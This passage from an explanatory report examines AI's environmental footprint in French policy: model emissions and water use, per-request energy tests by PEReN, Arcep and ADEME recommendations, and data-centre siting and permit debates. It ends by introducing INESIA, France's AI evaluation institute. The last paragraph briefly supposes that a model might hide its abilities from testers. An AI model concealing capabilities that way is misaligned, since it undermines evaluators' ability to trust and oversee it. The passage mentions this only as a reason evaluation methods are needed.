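Lucie's team attributed 76 cubic metres of water to the training run, which is 5 per cent of what the whole site evaporates in a year. This is probably about double the true on-site figure, because Lucie used 5 per cent of the H100 section alone, and that section accounts for less than half of the site's electricity. The estimate also excludes the water used to generate Lucie's electricity, which the team has left for its next version. At the 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour that the electricity company EDF reports, that would add about 450 cubic metres.

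The table sets both models beside earlier ones that Arcep reviewed.

| Model | Parameters | Emissions | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 552 t | Server electricity |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 30 t | Server electricity |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 124 t | All data-centre electricity, manufacturing and tests |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | about 9,000 t | Graphics chips' electricity |
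| Large 2 | 123 billion | 20,400 t | Electricity and manufacturing, perhaps some use |
| Lucie 7B | 7 billion | 21 t | Electricity and manufacturing, no failed runs |

GPT-3 and BLOOM are almost the same size, but OpenAI used about three times as much electricity to train GPT-3, and it came from a much more carbon-intensive grid. Mistral Large 2 has 18 times as many parameters as Lucie and nearly a thousand times the reported emissions. Differences in the grid, the amount of training and what each estimate counts probably all contribute, but Mistral has not published enough to separate their effects.

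### All the AI servers in the world

Most developers don't publish figures for their models, so *Impacts environnementaux de l'intelligence artificielle dans le monde* (Bordage, Derreumaux and Alfonsi, 2025) estimates AI's electricity use from sales of graphics chips. It estimates that 9 million chips were in use in 2025, in 1.13 million servers with eight chips each. It also estimates that each server draws 6.76 kilowatts at full load, runs at 67 per cent of capacity all year, and sits in a building with a PUE of 1.2. Multiplying these figures gives 54 terawatt-hours for the year. Storage and network equipment bring the total to 55, about 11 per cent of the electricity used by the world's data centres.

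The resulting emissions were an estimated 41 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, including 38 million from electricity. They are projected to reach 277 million tonnes in 2030, with electricity use at 368 terawatt-hours. The estimate covers training and use for all AI, generative or not, but excludes networks and users' devices.

Bordage and colleagues checked their result against The Shift Project's estimate of 32 million tonnes for 2025 and concluded that the two were close. The agreement is weaker than it looks because The Shift Project assumed much higher electricity use, 73 terawatt-hours, and much cleaner electricity. The Green IT figures imply about 690 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, far above the International Energy Agency's world average of 445 grams. Some of the difference may come from emissions upstream of power stations, such as those from coal mining. At 445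 grams, the Green IT total would fall from 41 million tonnes to about 28 million.

The forecast for 2030 multiplies every 2025 impact by 6.7. The team expected 61 million chips in 2030, 6.7 times as many as in 2025, and assumed that each would draw the same power as today. Newer chips draw more power than the H100, which would push the total up, while a cleaner grid or slower sales would bring it down.

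The study's most useful contribution is its range of 16 indicators. Climate change accounts for 31 per cent of the combined score, depletion of metals, minerals and fossil fuels for 21 per cent, fine particles for 18 per cent, and water pollution from excess nutrients for about the same. Moving every server to France, which the team concedes is impossible, would cut the climate impact by about 80 per cent, but it would hardly change the depletion of metals and minerals and would increase ionising radiation several-fold.

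Two of the comparisons it offers the public are less helpful. The first is that AI's emissions equal 9 per cent of the European Union's "sustainable budget" (11 per cent in the summary). That budget is 985 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per person per year, a fair share of what the planet can absorb, and Europeans emit several times as much. AI's worldwide emissions equal 1.3 per cent of the EU's actual emissions in 2023, which were 3.2 billion tonnes. The second is five potential deaths a day from fine particles, but the underlying indicator counts cases of disease, so the number of deaths should be lower.

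### What one request uses

Mistral also gave figures for a single reply from its chatbot, Le Chat. Generating a reply of 400 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), or about a page of text, emits 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent, consumes 45 millilitres of water and depletes resources equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. These figures exclude the user's phone or computer.

Google's figure for a typical text request to its Gemini model is 0.03 grams, 38 times less. Google lowered this figure by counting its purchases of clean power, a method AFNOR had rejected for claims of a positive environmental balance. Google also reported that the request uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, which alone would emit about 0.11 grams at the world's average carbon intensity. Differences in the length of replies, the hardware and the scope may explain the remaining tenfold gap, but neither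 company has published enough detail to tell. The estimates Arcep collected of the energy used by a text request also vary widely, mostly between 0.24 and 4 watt-hours.

Arcep wanted measurements that didn't depend on companies' own accounts, so it turned to PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. PEReN used Jean Zay to run 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 123 billion parameters and released between June 2024 and September 2025. According to PEReN's *Etude IA & Environnement*, the team ran each model on the fewest H100 chips it could fit on, up to four, and tested it on six sets of questions covering short facts, physical common sense, images, health, computer code and writing. Software checked the replies to questions with one right answer, and another AI model graded the rest, such as essays. The team divided the energy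 used by the number of questions to compare sets of different sizes, such as 164 coding problems and 5,000 health questions.

PEReN ran the tests with Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI for dangers. The tool worked just as well for comparing models' electricity use.

PEReN reported only the energy used by GPUs, because CPU readings varied a lot when it repeated the same test. This leaves out up to a third of the total, so the results are good for comparing models but unreliable as estimates of each model's total energy use.

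The number of parameters affected energy use more than anything else, as Mistral had also found, but models of very different sizes sometimes used the same amount. Some economical models answered as well as models that used far more. Three design choices explain much of the variation:

- A "mixture of experts" model activates only part of its network for each request. These models used 45 per cent less energy on average than ordinary models of the same size.
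- Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, and saved 39 per cent on average.
- A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised consumption by as much as 92 per cent on average, and by up to 849 per cent for writing code. The gain in quality varied a great deal from one task to another.

If the first two savings multiply, a model with both uses about a third of the energy of an ordinary model. Turning on reasoning mode for a coding task could then raise its consumption to three times that of the ordinary model without reasoning, so a user's choice of setting can more than cancel savings that took engineers years to achieve.

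These tests support the French hope that buyers can choose frugal models without giving up quality, at least for everyday questions. They don't establish that a small model can replace the largest ones on the hardest problems. PEReN could not test models above 125 billion parameters or closed services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and its machines had no internet connection for testing web search. PEReN also found that the specialised models in its sample did not always do better on specialised tasks. The sample was small, but this finding counts against the recommendation of specialised models in the position paper that Inria and the ecology ministry had prepared for the Paris summit.

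PEReN remarks in passing that an older kind of AI, or even a simple script, could handle some simple tasks using far less energy, but it did not test these alternatives. AFNOR's definition of frugality begins with this comparison, which none of the four French teams made.

### From one user to billions of requests

Ten page-long replies a day from Le Chat, at 1.14 grams each, emit about 4.2 kilograms of CO2 equivalent a year. Arcep gives the average footprint of an adult in France as 8.5 tonnes in 2023, about 2,000 times as much. That figure comes from ABC, a carbon-accounting association, and Citepa, the body that compiles the national emissions inventory. The replies' emissions are 0.4 per cent of the stricter "sustainable budget" of 985 kilograms. The replies also consume 164 litres of water a year, about what a person in France uses in a day.

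Nobody needs to feel guilty about 4.2 kilograms. But the sum covers only text, on one service, and leaves out training.

Generating images and video takes more energy than generating text, though estimates of the ratio vary. Arcep, citing a study by Luccioni and colleagues, reports that making an image takes about 60 times as much energy as generating text. PEReN cites the same researchers for a factor of ten, and adds that newer work has lowered estimates of emissions by a factor of ten or more. The International Energy Agency's preliminary estimate for a six-second video is 115 watt-hours, as much as about 340 text requests at the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's chief executive gives for ChatGPT. Generating one such video a day for a year would emit about 19 kilograms of CO2 at the world average carbon intensity of electricity.

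Agents could change this calculation more. An agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, using search engines, calendars and other software, and it may query a model many times before it finishes. Arcep cites a Green IT estimate that agents cause up to 60 times the emissions and water consumption of an ordinary generative service, but warns that the evidence is limited. At that rate, ten agent tasks a day would emit 250 kilograms a year, or 3 per cent of the average French footprint. People may also leave agents running while they do something else, so the time they have no longer limits how much AI they can use.

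In July 2025 ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion requests a day. Arcep calculates that a year of requests at this rate uses between 310 and 3,650 gigawatt-hours and emits between 138,000 and 1.6 million tonnes, depending on the energy per request. If Mistral's 20,400 tonnes all came from training, a service answering that many requests with page-long replies would emit as much in about a week. For popular services, emissions from use can therefore soon exceed those from training, though Arcep declines to say which are larger in general.

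Even the top of Arcep's range is under 7 per cent of the 55 terawatt-hours that the Green IT team estimated for all AI, so the world's best-known chatbot probably accounts for a small part of AI's electricity use. The rest goes to training, images and video, business software, the systems that choose what people see online, and other companies' services. A person who stops asking a chatbot for recipes hardly affects these other uses.

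### ADEME's opinion of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 ADEME published a formal opinion concluding that generative AI has significant environmental impacts. The agency's summary, *IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026), attributes most of these impacts to the electricity that data centres use to train and run models. Server manufacturing, building on land and water consumption also contribute.

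Two-thirds of French users' digital activity depends on data centres abroad, where electricity is usually much dirtier than on France's low-carbon grid. ADEME now counts those foreign data centres, and its estimate of data centres' share of the digital sector's carbon footprint has risen from 16 per cent to 46 per cent.

ADEME was sceptical about "AI for green", the use of AI for environmental purposes, which the digital industry often promotes. It called the environmental benefits of AI uncertain and, for now, limited. It was also concerned that the promise of future savings leads people to play down the footprint AI already has. ADEME pointed out that environmental applications are a small minority of AI uses, and that most of them don't use generative AI or agents, which cause most of AI's environmental impact.

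The second point is stronger. If a forecasting program helps a grid operator use more wind power, the saving comes from that program, so a chatbot's owner can't claim it. The distinction could become less clear if general-purpose models start doing this kind of work, and ADEME accepts that useful new applications could emerge quickly.

ADEME's earlier case studies had found that digital technology can help, though the net gains varied widely. Two of the studies covered applications that don't need a large language model. In the first, software adjusted the limit on a power line's current to the weather, because lines can safely carry more when wind cools them. This reduced emissions in almost every configuration ADEME tried, compared with a fixed, cautious limit. The second application, connected street lighting, did worse, and its net effect was negative once ADEME included the risk of rebound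 and of new uses.

ADEME recommended a common method of measurement. In the meantime, it recommended a quick tool to help people recognise services designed with the environment in mind, based on AFNOR's specification and a similar French guide to digital services. It also recommended letting users switch off AI features in ordinary software, as the CESE had proposed in 2024. ADEME supported moving data centres to France, but only where they replace computing done abroad, since a new French data centre that only adds capacity does not reduce emissions.

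### Is the footprint small?

These same French figures can support a good case that AI's footprint gets too much attention. If 30 million people in France each asked for ten replies a day, they would add about 125,000 tonnes a year, or 0.02 per cent of the country's carbon footprint. ADEME estimates that AI as a whole uses 13 per cent of the data-centre electricity behind French digital services. Applying that share to those data centres' 13.5 million tonnes of emissions in 2022 gives a little under 2 million tonnes, or 0.3 per cent of the national footprint. This estimate is rough because it mixes years and uses electricity as a stand-in for carbon, but it would have to be ten times too low for AI to be a leading source of French emissions. Worldwide, the Green IT estimate of 41 million tonnes is less than a thousandth of the more than 50 billion tonnes that humanity emits each year.

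AI would therefore more than offset its own emissions if it helped cut world emissions by 0.1 per cent. Arcep cites work by Stern and colleagues suggesting that AI could reduce emissions from electricity, cars, and meat and dairy. A chatbot may also save energy directly. The analyst Charles Duprat argues that one good answer can replace several web searches, and that the auctions behind search advertising use 15 to 44 per cent of a search's energy without giving the user any information. Engineers also continue to make AI systems more efficient with techniques such as quantisation.

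The best reply is that AI's footprint is growing. Even if the 41 million tonnes are accurate, they cover only one year, and the Green IT team expects the industry's stock of chips to grow nearly sevenfold by 2030. It forecasts emissions of 277 million tonnes, three-quarters of what France emitted within its borders in 2024. Most industries need to cut their emissions over those years. Under the draft of France's latest low-carbon strategy, the digital sector would only have to stabilise its own by 2030 to 2035, and AI makes even that harder. Google and Microsoft admitted in 2024 that AI had put their 2030 climate targets in doubt. Data centres of all kinds already use nearly a fifth of Ireland's electricity.

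The promised savings are also less certain than the footprint. Stern and colleagues themselves doubt that the market alone will steer AI towards cutting emissions. The Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, wrote in *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) that improvements made possible by AI could offset only part of its pressure on resources. Search engines now put AI summaries above their usual links, and many people get these summaries without asking for them. Chatbots that were supposed to replace searches are adding to them. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on Mistral's assessment, wants companies to also count the emissions of the activities their AI makes possible. If an oil company uses AI to extract more oil, the extra emissions could far exceed those of the servers.

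On the evidence for 2025, the sceptics are right that AI's carbon footprint was small for a country and tiny for an individual. It was probably also smaller than many people who worry about it imagine. The case for treating it as a serious risk depends on forecasts, and those published for 2030 differ by a factor of two on electricity alone. Green IT forecasts 368 terawatt-hours and The Shift Project forecasts 774. AI can also cause serious local shortages of metals, water and grid access, even when its share of world emissions is small.

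### Why the figures are missing

Better data would settle some of this dispute. Arcep reports that companies had disclosed no environmental information for 84 per cent of 754 AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Indirect information, such as the model's size, was available for 14 per cent, and a direct figure for 2 per cent. Arcep takes these percentages from Luccioni and colleagues, whose study appears to have measured shares of model use rather than shares of the number of models. If so, the problem is worse than Arcep suggests, because the public knows least about the most popular models.

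Arcep gives three likely reasons for companies' silence about their models' footprints: a few companies dominate the market and face little pressure, there is no shared method, and customers seldom ask. Silence also protects trade secrets, because calculating a model's footprint requires knowing its size, how long it trained, on which chips and in which country, all of which competitors would like to know. A company that publishes an honest figure also risks looking worse than rivals that publish a flattering one or none, as the gap between Mistral's and Google's figures illustrates.

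EU law had done little to change this by May 2026. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption but can give an estimate or, failing that, the computing resources used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but don't have to publish it. Arcep calls the energy used to train and run models a significant blind spot in the Act wherever providers don't estimate it themselves. Under other articles, the European Commission can request standards on energy and resource use and must encourage voluntary codes of conduct. It doesn't have to report on how well the standards or codes have worked until August 2028.

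Two other EU laws require environmental reporting, but not for individual AI models. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and other environmental indicators, though many have not yet done so. The second law requires large companies to publish sustainability reports, but the EU has narrowed it to those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Company-wide totals also reveal little about any one chatbot. No EU rule required providers to tell users how much energy a reply uses. The Commission was studying an energy and emissions label for AI, and opened a consultation on measurement in April 2026.

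### What Arcep recommends

Arcep's nine recommendations, published with the PEReN results, are mostly about closing these gaps. It wants the EU to let national telecoms regulators collect environmental data from the whole AI industry, including chipmakers and model developers. This would give bodies like Arcep more power, but Arcep can cite its yearly survey in support. In 2027 the survey will add cloud companies and assess how far their processors can run AI. Arcep would also require chipmakers and the main AI providers to publish environmental information, perhaps through mandatory labels like those on fridges, and base every assessment on the standard life cycle methods.

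Arcep then proposes using funding and law to encourage economical design. Applicants for AI grants under France 2030, the state's investment plan, must already estimate their model's environmental impact with an online calculator. Arcep would extend such conditions to European funding and make frugality a major criterion in public contracts. It doubts that voluntary guides are enough, since a provider loses nothing when a resource-intensive service drains a customer's phone battery, and it asks the EU to make ecodesign a legal requirement for AI services.

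Companies increasingly build AI into search engines, messaging apps and office software and turn it on by default. In its recommendation closest to digital sobriety, Arcep wants users to be able to switch this AI off or replace it with a competitor's, and suggests adapting the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, for this purpose. Because a default setting applies to millions of people, changing it could reduce AI's footprint more than asking individuals to use less AI.

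Arcep's last three recommendations are about where and how Europe should build more data centres. It encourages building them in countries with low-carbon electricity, such as France, and does not propose a ceiling on AI's consumption.

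## Data centres in France: restraint or national advantage, 2025 and 2026

Arcep recommended building data centres where electricity is low in carbon, an argument the French government had already been using to attract investors for more than a year. The Shift Project shared the concern about carbon but concluded instead that France should cap the electricity its data centres use.

### The offer to investors

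The €109 billion that Macron announced at the Paris summit consisted of investors' pledges, not public spending. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion, and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, promised €20 billion. The government had identified 35 sites that could take large data centres, and the Autorité de la concurrence reported in December 2025 that the government had since found another 28.

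The Emirati money led to plans for a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with Mistral, Nvidia and the public bank Bpifrance as partners. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Running at full power all year, the campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours, more than all the data centres in France used annually at the start of the decade.

Senator Patrick Chaize made the case for building data centres in France in a February 2026 committee report, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’implantation des centres de données* (Chaize, 2026). He describes French electricity as 95 per cent low-carbon, reliable and fairly cheap, whereas German power costs more and Spain's grid is less stable. Price probably matters to operators at least as much as carbon, since electricity makes up 30 to 50 per cent of a data centre's running costs.

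He also argues that servers in France make the country less dependent on foreign infrastructure and foreign law. This is true of servers that French companies own, but American law can apply to data that American companies hold, wherever they keep it. Jobs are a weaker argument. Chaize counts about 50,000 direct and indirect jobs, and the competition authority, which gives a similar total, calls the number relatively modest.

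The capacity forecasts don't fit the pledges very well. According to Chaize, French data centres have 715 megawatts installed, and 52 projects could raise this to 2,300 megawatts in 2035. The Fouju campus alone would account for most of that increase. Either officials expect few of the 63 sites to be running at full size by then, or the forecast leaves some of them out. The figures for current capacity are also uncertain, since Chaize gives Germany about 1,000 megawatts while the competition authority gives Frankfurt alone 2,900.

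### Faster permits

Investors complain most about delays. Developers in France wait two to three years for building and environmental permits, and five to seven years for an electricity grid connection.

Article 15 of a bill to simplify economic life would let the government classify large data centres as projects of major national interest, a status created for industry. The state could then bring local planning rules into line with the project. The developer might also get an exemption from the rules on protected species, a higher place in the queue for a grid connection and, if Parliament agreed, relief from limits on building on open land. When Chaize reported, negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on a text, but the final vote had not yet taken place.

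To qualify, a project must be particularly important for the digital transition, the ecological transition or national sovereignty. One of these is enough, so a data centre with no environmental merit could qualify on sovereignty and then be exempt from some environmental rules. The low-carbon grid helps to justify building in France, but the article does not require any project to reduce emissions.

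Quicker permits would also not shorten the longer delay, which is the wait for a grid connection, unless the state moves data centres up the queue. Other customers would then have to wait, and these may include factories that want to replace gas boilers with electric ones.

### When a French data centre cuts emissions

The condition ADEME attached to moving data centres to France, that they replace computing done abroad, makes a large difference. The table is based on a 100-megawatt data centre that runs at full power all year and uses 876 gigawatt-hours. It applies the Polish and French carbon intensities used earlier, 581 and 33 grams per kilowatt-hour, and assumes 400 grams for a gas-fired power station.

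| What the new French data centre does | Change in yearly emissions from electricity |
|---|---|
| Replaces an identical one in Poland | 480,000 t less |
| Adds capacity, and France generates more electricity to supply it | 29,000 t more |
| Adds capacity, using electricity that France would have exported to replace gas power | 350,000 t more |

The last row matters because France has surplus electricity. It exported a record 89 terawatt-hours net in 2024, and the government is offering this electricity to data centres. Some of those exports let neighbouring countries burn less gas and coal. At other times, reactors run below capacity because nobody needs the power, and a data centre could then use it with almost no effect on the climate. The effect of added data-centre capacity therefore lies somewhere between the last two rows.

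Supporters of building can reply that the computing will happen anyway, so a campus at Fouju replaces one that would otherwise be built in Texas. This argument holds if demand for AI is fixed. The Shift Project thinks that it isn't, and that companies are building computing capacity well ahead of demand and then finding uses for it. If so, much of the new French capacity adds to the global total. Outsiders cannot determine which view is right, and article 15 would not require developers to show that their projects replace capacity elsewhere.

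### Forecasts for 2035

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, expects data centres to use 12 to 20 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 19 to 28 in 2035, according to the competition authority. The upper figures for 2035 would be nearly 4 per cent of national consumption. ADEME and The Shift Project expect higher consumption.

| Forecaster | Starting point | Forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | About 10 TWh in the early 2020s | 19 to 28 TWh |
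| The Shift Project | About 2 per cent of French consumption, or 9 TWh | Four times as much, or about 35 TWh |
| ADEME | Not given in its July 2026 summary | Up to 3.7 times as much |

Multiplying RTE's 10 terawatt-hours by ADEME's factor of 3.7 gives 37 terawatt-hours, a third more than the top of RTE's range. The gap may arise because the two bodies count different things. ADEME says its forecasts cover data centres "for French uses", and most of that use depends on servers abroad, whereas RTE counts electricity drawn from the French grid. If so, ADEME's forecast can be much higher than RTE's without contradicting it.

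ADEME's summary doesn't give scenarios or a base year for the 3.7 multiplier, or the agency's assumptions about future AI use and chip efficiency. These assumptions largely determine the result, so the multiplier is useful as a warning that demand could grow very fast, but not for deciding how many power lines to build. ADEME expects data centres' electricity consumption worldwide to double at most between 2025 and 2030, from 485 terawatt-hours.

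### The Shift Project's ceiling

The Shift Project's *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2025) compares several paths for French data centres up to 2035, including one with the investments announced at the Paris summit and a lower "target" path. A group of 15 people worked on it for 15 months and carried out more than 70 interviews. They concluded that the sector could not meet its 2030 climate targets on its present course, whether one counts only emissions on French soil or the whole footprint.

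The think tank The Shift Project estimates in *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2026), a presentation of its results, that data centres could account for about a quarter of the increase in France's electricity consumption between 2020 and 2035. Transport, heating and much of industry can stop using fossil fuels completely only by switching to electricity, and the plans for that switch had not included data centres. The government is inviting data centres because France has low-carbon electricity, which The Shift Project wants to save for cars, heat pumps and steelworks.

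It asks the government to set and enforce a maximum path for data centres' electricity use, and to include a path for the sector in the national low-carbon strategy. It also calls for a public count of data centres and their consumption, use of the frugal AI guidelines, and an informed citizens' debate on the proper place of AI. These measures are somewhat urgent because owners expect a data centre to pay for itself over 15 to 25 years, and those built now will still be running in the 2040s.

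The Shift Project forecasts that data centres worldwide will use between 1,250 and 1,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is on the high side. They used 420 in 2024, and at the recent growth rate of 13 per cent a year they would use about 870 in 2030. The Shift Project's figure includes cryptocurrencies, but reaching it would also require faster growth. As evidence that growth will speed up, the group cites committed investment, granted permits and sites under construction. This is good evidence for 2027 and 2028 but weaker evidence for 2030, because investors can cancel the later projects.

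A bigger difficulty for a French ceiling is that operators could put their servers elsewhere. A limit that sent more computing to Poland would raise emissions. A ceiling works as climate policy only if people also use less computing or other countries set limits too. The Shift Project calls for worldwide carbon targets for the sector, but France cannot impose those alone.

One of its recommendations reverses the displacement claim. The Shift Project, an environmental campaign group, asks the state not to let AI take training budgets and public debate away from the environmental transition.

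### Marseille and the call for a moratorium

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group best known for opposing surveillance, worked in Marseille with a local collective called Le Nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was under our feet"). Many submarine cables come ashore in the city, and the American company Digital Realty runs several data centres in and around the port.

The campaigners' main objection is about who gets the local electricity. Ships in port burn fuel to power their lights and machinery, which pollutes nearby neighbourhoods. They could plug in instead if the quays had enough power, but La Quadrature argues that data centres compete for the same grid capacity. The Shift Project also cites Marseille as an example of conflict over grid connections, along with the Paris region, where it describes the connection queue as full on every line.

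This objection still applies in districts where data centres have taken the spare capacity, even if they use only 2 per cent of France's electricity. It also applies when the electricity is low-carbon, since the people who live by the port want it too.

In 2025 La Quadrature and its allies campaigned against article 15 and called for a moratorium on large data centres until the public had debated which digital infrastructure it wanted. Questioning the need before building is close to AFNOR's idea of frugality, but here it was applied to a whole industry. The campaigners also had reasons that had little to do with the environment, including concern about the power of large technology companies. Deputies passed the simplification bill in June 2025 without a moratorium. The citizens' convention had made a similar demand about 5G five years earlier, and it did not lead to a moratorium either.

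Opposition extended beyond France. In June 2026, forty mayors from around the world signed a pact in response to the growth of AI data centres (Euronews, *Quarante maires signent un pacte face à l’essor des centres de données*, 2026). By September, the French environmental news site Vert was publishing a guide for worried readers. *Où sont-ils ?* (Poirier, 2026) describes a recent run of "extravagant" projects but warns that some of the dangers people attribute to data centres are imaginary.

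From 2022, a halt to new grid connections for data centres in Ireland amounted to a moratorium in practice. Some operators responded by building their own power stations, supplied by the gas network. Supporters of limits can cite Ireland as a warning about unplanned growth, but it also shows a risk of moratoriums, because halting only grid connections can lead operators to burn more fossil fuel.

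### The bill that senators rejected

The Senate's economic affairs committee rejected a much milder bill on 25 February 2026, on Chaize's advice. The bill would have allowed local planners to say where they wanted data centres. It would also have charged operators for cooling water, extended two property taxes to them, and required them to reuse waste heat. It would not have limited how many data centres companies could build.

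Chaize argued that existing rules already covered most of this. He had a good case on water. French data centres consumed 681,000 cubic metres in 2023, about 0.02 per cent of the water used for economic activity. Operators can cool servers with a lot of water or a lot of electricity, and in France they mostly choose electricity because it is cheap. But the 2023 figure covers only the water that data centres use directly. Mistral's broader count for a single language model equalled two-fifths of that national total. Saving water by using more electricity also adds to the demand that worries The Shift Project.

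He considered the water charge too low to change anyone's behaviour, which is a reason to raise it, but he considered the property taxes a significant burden, though by his own figures one of them would have cost the main existing sites in the Paris region between €50,000 and €180,000 a year. A 20-megawatt data centre at full power uses about 175,000 megawatt-hours a year, so each euro of electricity tax relief per megawatt-hour saves its owner about €175,000 a year, close to the top of that range.

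Chaize was more open about another reason, writing that new taxes would contradict the message the government had sent investors at the Paris summit. He wanted Parliament to pass article 15 and then leave the rules unchanged.

He preferred the incentive in his own *loi REEN*, which attached environmental conditions to the reduced rate of electricity tax that data centres have paid since 2019. The conditions are due to apply from 1 January 2027, more than five years after Parliament voted for them. An operator will then have to meet targets on electricity, water and waste heat to pay the reduced rate of €10 per megawatt-hour on consumption above one gigawatt-hour. As of February 2026, the government had not published the decree setting those targets.

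### Frugality as a selling point

In its study of December 2025, the competition authority was concerned that a few large companies might secure the best sites and the nuclear electricity, leaving smaller rivals to wait for a connection. An AI data centre can need 100 megawatts or more, compared with 10 to 25 for an ordinary one, so a few early customers can use up an area's capacity and leave others without access to the low-carbon power that gives France its advantage. The study was about markets, and the authority declined to judge whether AI does more environmental good than harm.

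The authority also treated frugality as something companies could compete on, like price or quality. A small developer that can't afford to train the largest models might win customers with a model that uses less energy. Such competition depends on reliable figures, and the authority warned that buyers need common standards to compare services.

The competition authority's version of frugality is a sensible way to reward efficient suppliers, and it can change which AI people buy. But markets are poor at rewarding buyers who question the need for AI. When a town hall decides against a chatbot, no AI company gains a customer, so suppliers have no reason to suggest doing without.

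In a political opinion on the carbon cost of AI, deputies in the Assemblée nationale argue that no credible policy to limit AI is possible until companies publish transparent, comparable data about their models. They recommend a French "third way" between American and Chinese strategies, with support for French and European companies that accept transparency and reduce their impact.

Taken literally, this lets companies delay limits by withholding data. It is also too strong. Regulators need data on each model to rate or label models, but they can cap a data centre's electricity use with only a meter, which electricity suppliers already have.

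### The Senate report of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Senate's committee on regional planning and sustainable development presented the results of its inquiry into AI's environmental footprint. The full title of the Sénat's *L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA* describes the footprint as a challenge for the planet and an opportunity for France and Europe. The rapporteurs, Republicans Guillaume Chevrollier and Damien Michallet and Socialist Simon Uzenat, were following up the committee's 2020 work. Carbonnet (2026), in *Faire la transition vers une IA durable constitue un impératif environnemental*, quotes the committee's new message that sustainable AI is an environmental imperative but could also make France more competitive.

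The senators expect AI to use more electricity, water and minerals, though they found it hard to separate its footprint from that of digital technology in general. According to Archimag's *L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA, un défi pour la planète* (2026), Chevrollier pointed to its growing use. The share of people in France who use AI rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2026.

Their argument for an opportunity depends on the low-carbon share of electricity, which they put at 95 per cent in France, 47 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in China. They recommend building data centres in France and want developers to concentrate on small, specialised models. LaLIST's *Rapport : L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, mentions the development of frugal AI among the recommendations.

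On water, the senators relied on the same figure of 681,000 cubic metres as Chaize. Le Fil IA's *L’IA est un défi environnemental pour la planète* (2026), a software-generated summary of an article on the news site Next, adds that the cooling towers that use the most water evaporate about 80 per cent of what they take in. Other cooling systems are more common in France. The senators also complained that reliable data on data centres' water and electricity use were still missing, which weakens their reassurance about French water.

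The comparison of grids is sound, since a server that would otherwise run on American or Chinese electricity does less harm to the climate in France. But the opportunity exists only if French capacity replaces capacity elsewhere, as ADEME specifies, and even then it does little about metals. The recommendation on specialised models is less certain than it sounds, because PEReN found mixed results for them.

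Nine days later the Green IT association presented a new report with a much blunter conclusion. Its experts argued that the only effective way to reduce AI's impact in the short term is for people to use less of it, and that no technical solution would work at the scale required. Carenews' *Eaux, ressources, climat* (2026) reports that the association's proposals partly matched those of the parliamentary inquiry. Both wanted a smaller footprint, but Green IT wanted the 48 per cent cited by Chevrollier to change their habits, while the senators' main proposals would supply those users with cleaner electricity and smaller models.

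The government does not appear to have formally responded to the senators by early December 2026. Their main recommendation was something the government was already doing, so it had little reason to object.

### What survives of questioning the need

By 2026, France had quite demanding efficiency rules for data centres. Under a decree of 29 December 2025, centres above one megawatt must reuse their waste heat unless a cost-benefit analysis shows that this is not feasible. The tax conditions due in 2027 reward low use of electricity and water. These requirements apply to each centre and do not limit how many an operator can build.

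Chaize described the tax targets as ambitious aims for environmental "sobriety", but they measure each data centre's performance and set no overall limit. The companies that build the most data centres can therefore be the ones that meet the targets most easily.

One partial exception is that developers of data centres that cost more than €100 million will have to assess energy sobriety as well as efficiency. A demanding official could use this to ask what the computing is for and whether a smaller building would do. But developers only have to carry out the assessment, and Chaize's account of it mentions waste heat but no test of whether the data centre is needed.

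One reasonable objection is that planning law is the wrong place for such a test. French officials don't ask whether the country needs another car factory, and a data centre's customers may know better than a prefect what its computing is worth. On that view, the hospital or town hall considering an AI service should ask whether it is needed. AFNOR's specification was written for these organisations, but it is voluntary.

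French law does, however, require developers to justify a project when it would destroy the habitat of a protected species. They must show an imperative reason of overriding public interest and the lack of a satisfactory alternative. This is similar to AFNOR's first condition, although the law's purpose is to protect species rather than save electricity. For industrial projects of major national interest, the government can recognise the overriding public interest in advance, by decree. Article 15 would allow data centres to qualify as projects of major national interest.

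## Catastrophic risk in French policy, from 2025 to the Paris Call of November 2026

France began building a national capacity to test AI for dangers shortly before the Paris summit, when the government launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory, says the institute's purposes are national security and public trust, and considers trust fundamental to AI's spread through society.

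### An institute made of existing bodies

INESIA's four members are LNE, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, and PEReN, the unit that later measured the electricity use of open-weight models for Arcep. The general secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, and the environment ministry has no part in it.

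Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that INESIA's mission is to bring together existing specialist bodies. Its resources are therefore mostly those of its members, which all have other work. PEReN's small team of engineers could be testing a model's electricity use one month and its security the next, so the two kinds of risk may compete for the same people. But the two kinds of testing have much in common, and PEReN ran its energy tests with a British tool designed for safety testing.

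LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software, image processing and robots. That experience is useful for judging whether a system does its job reliably, but testers need different methods to find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or would hide its abilities from them.

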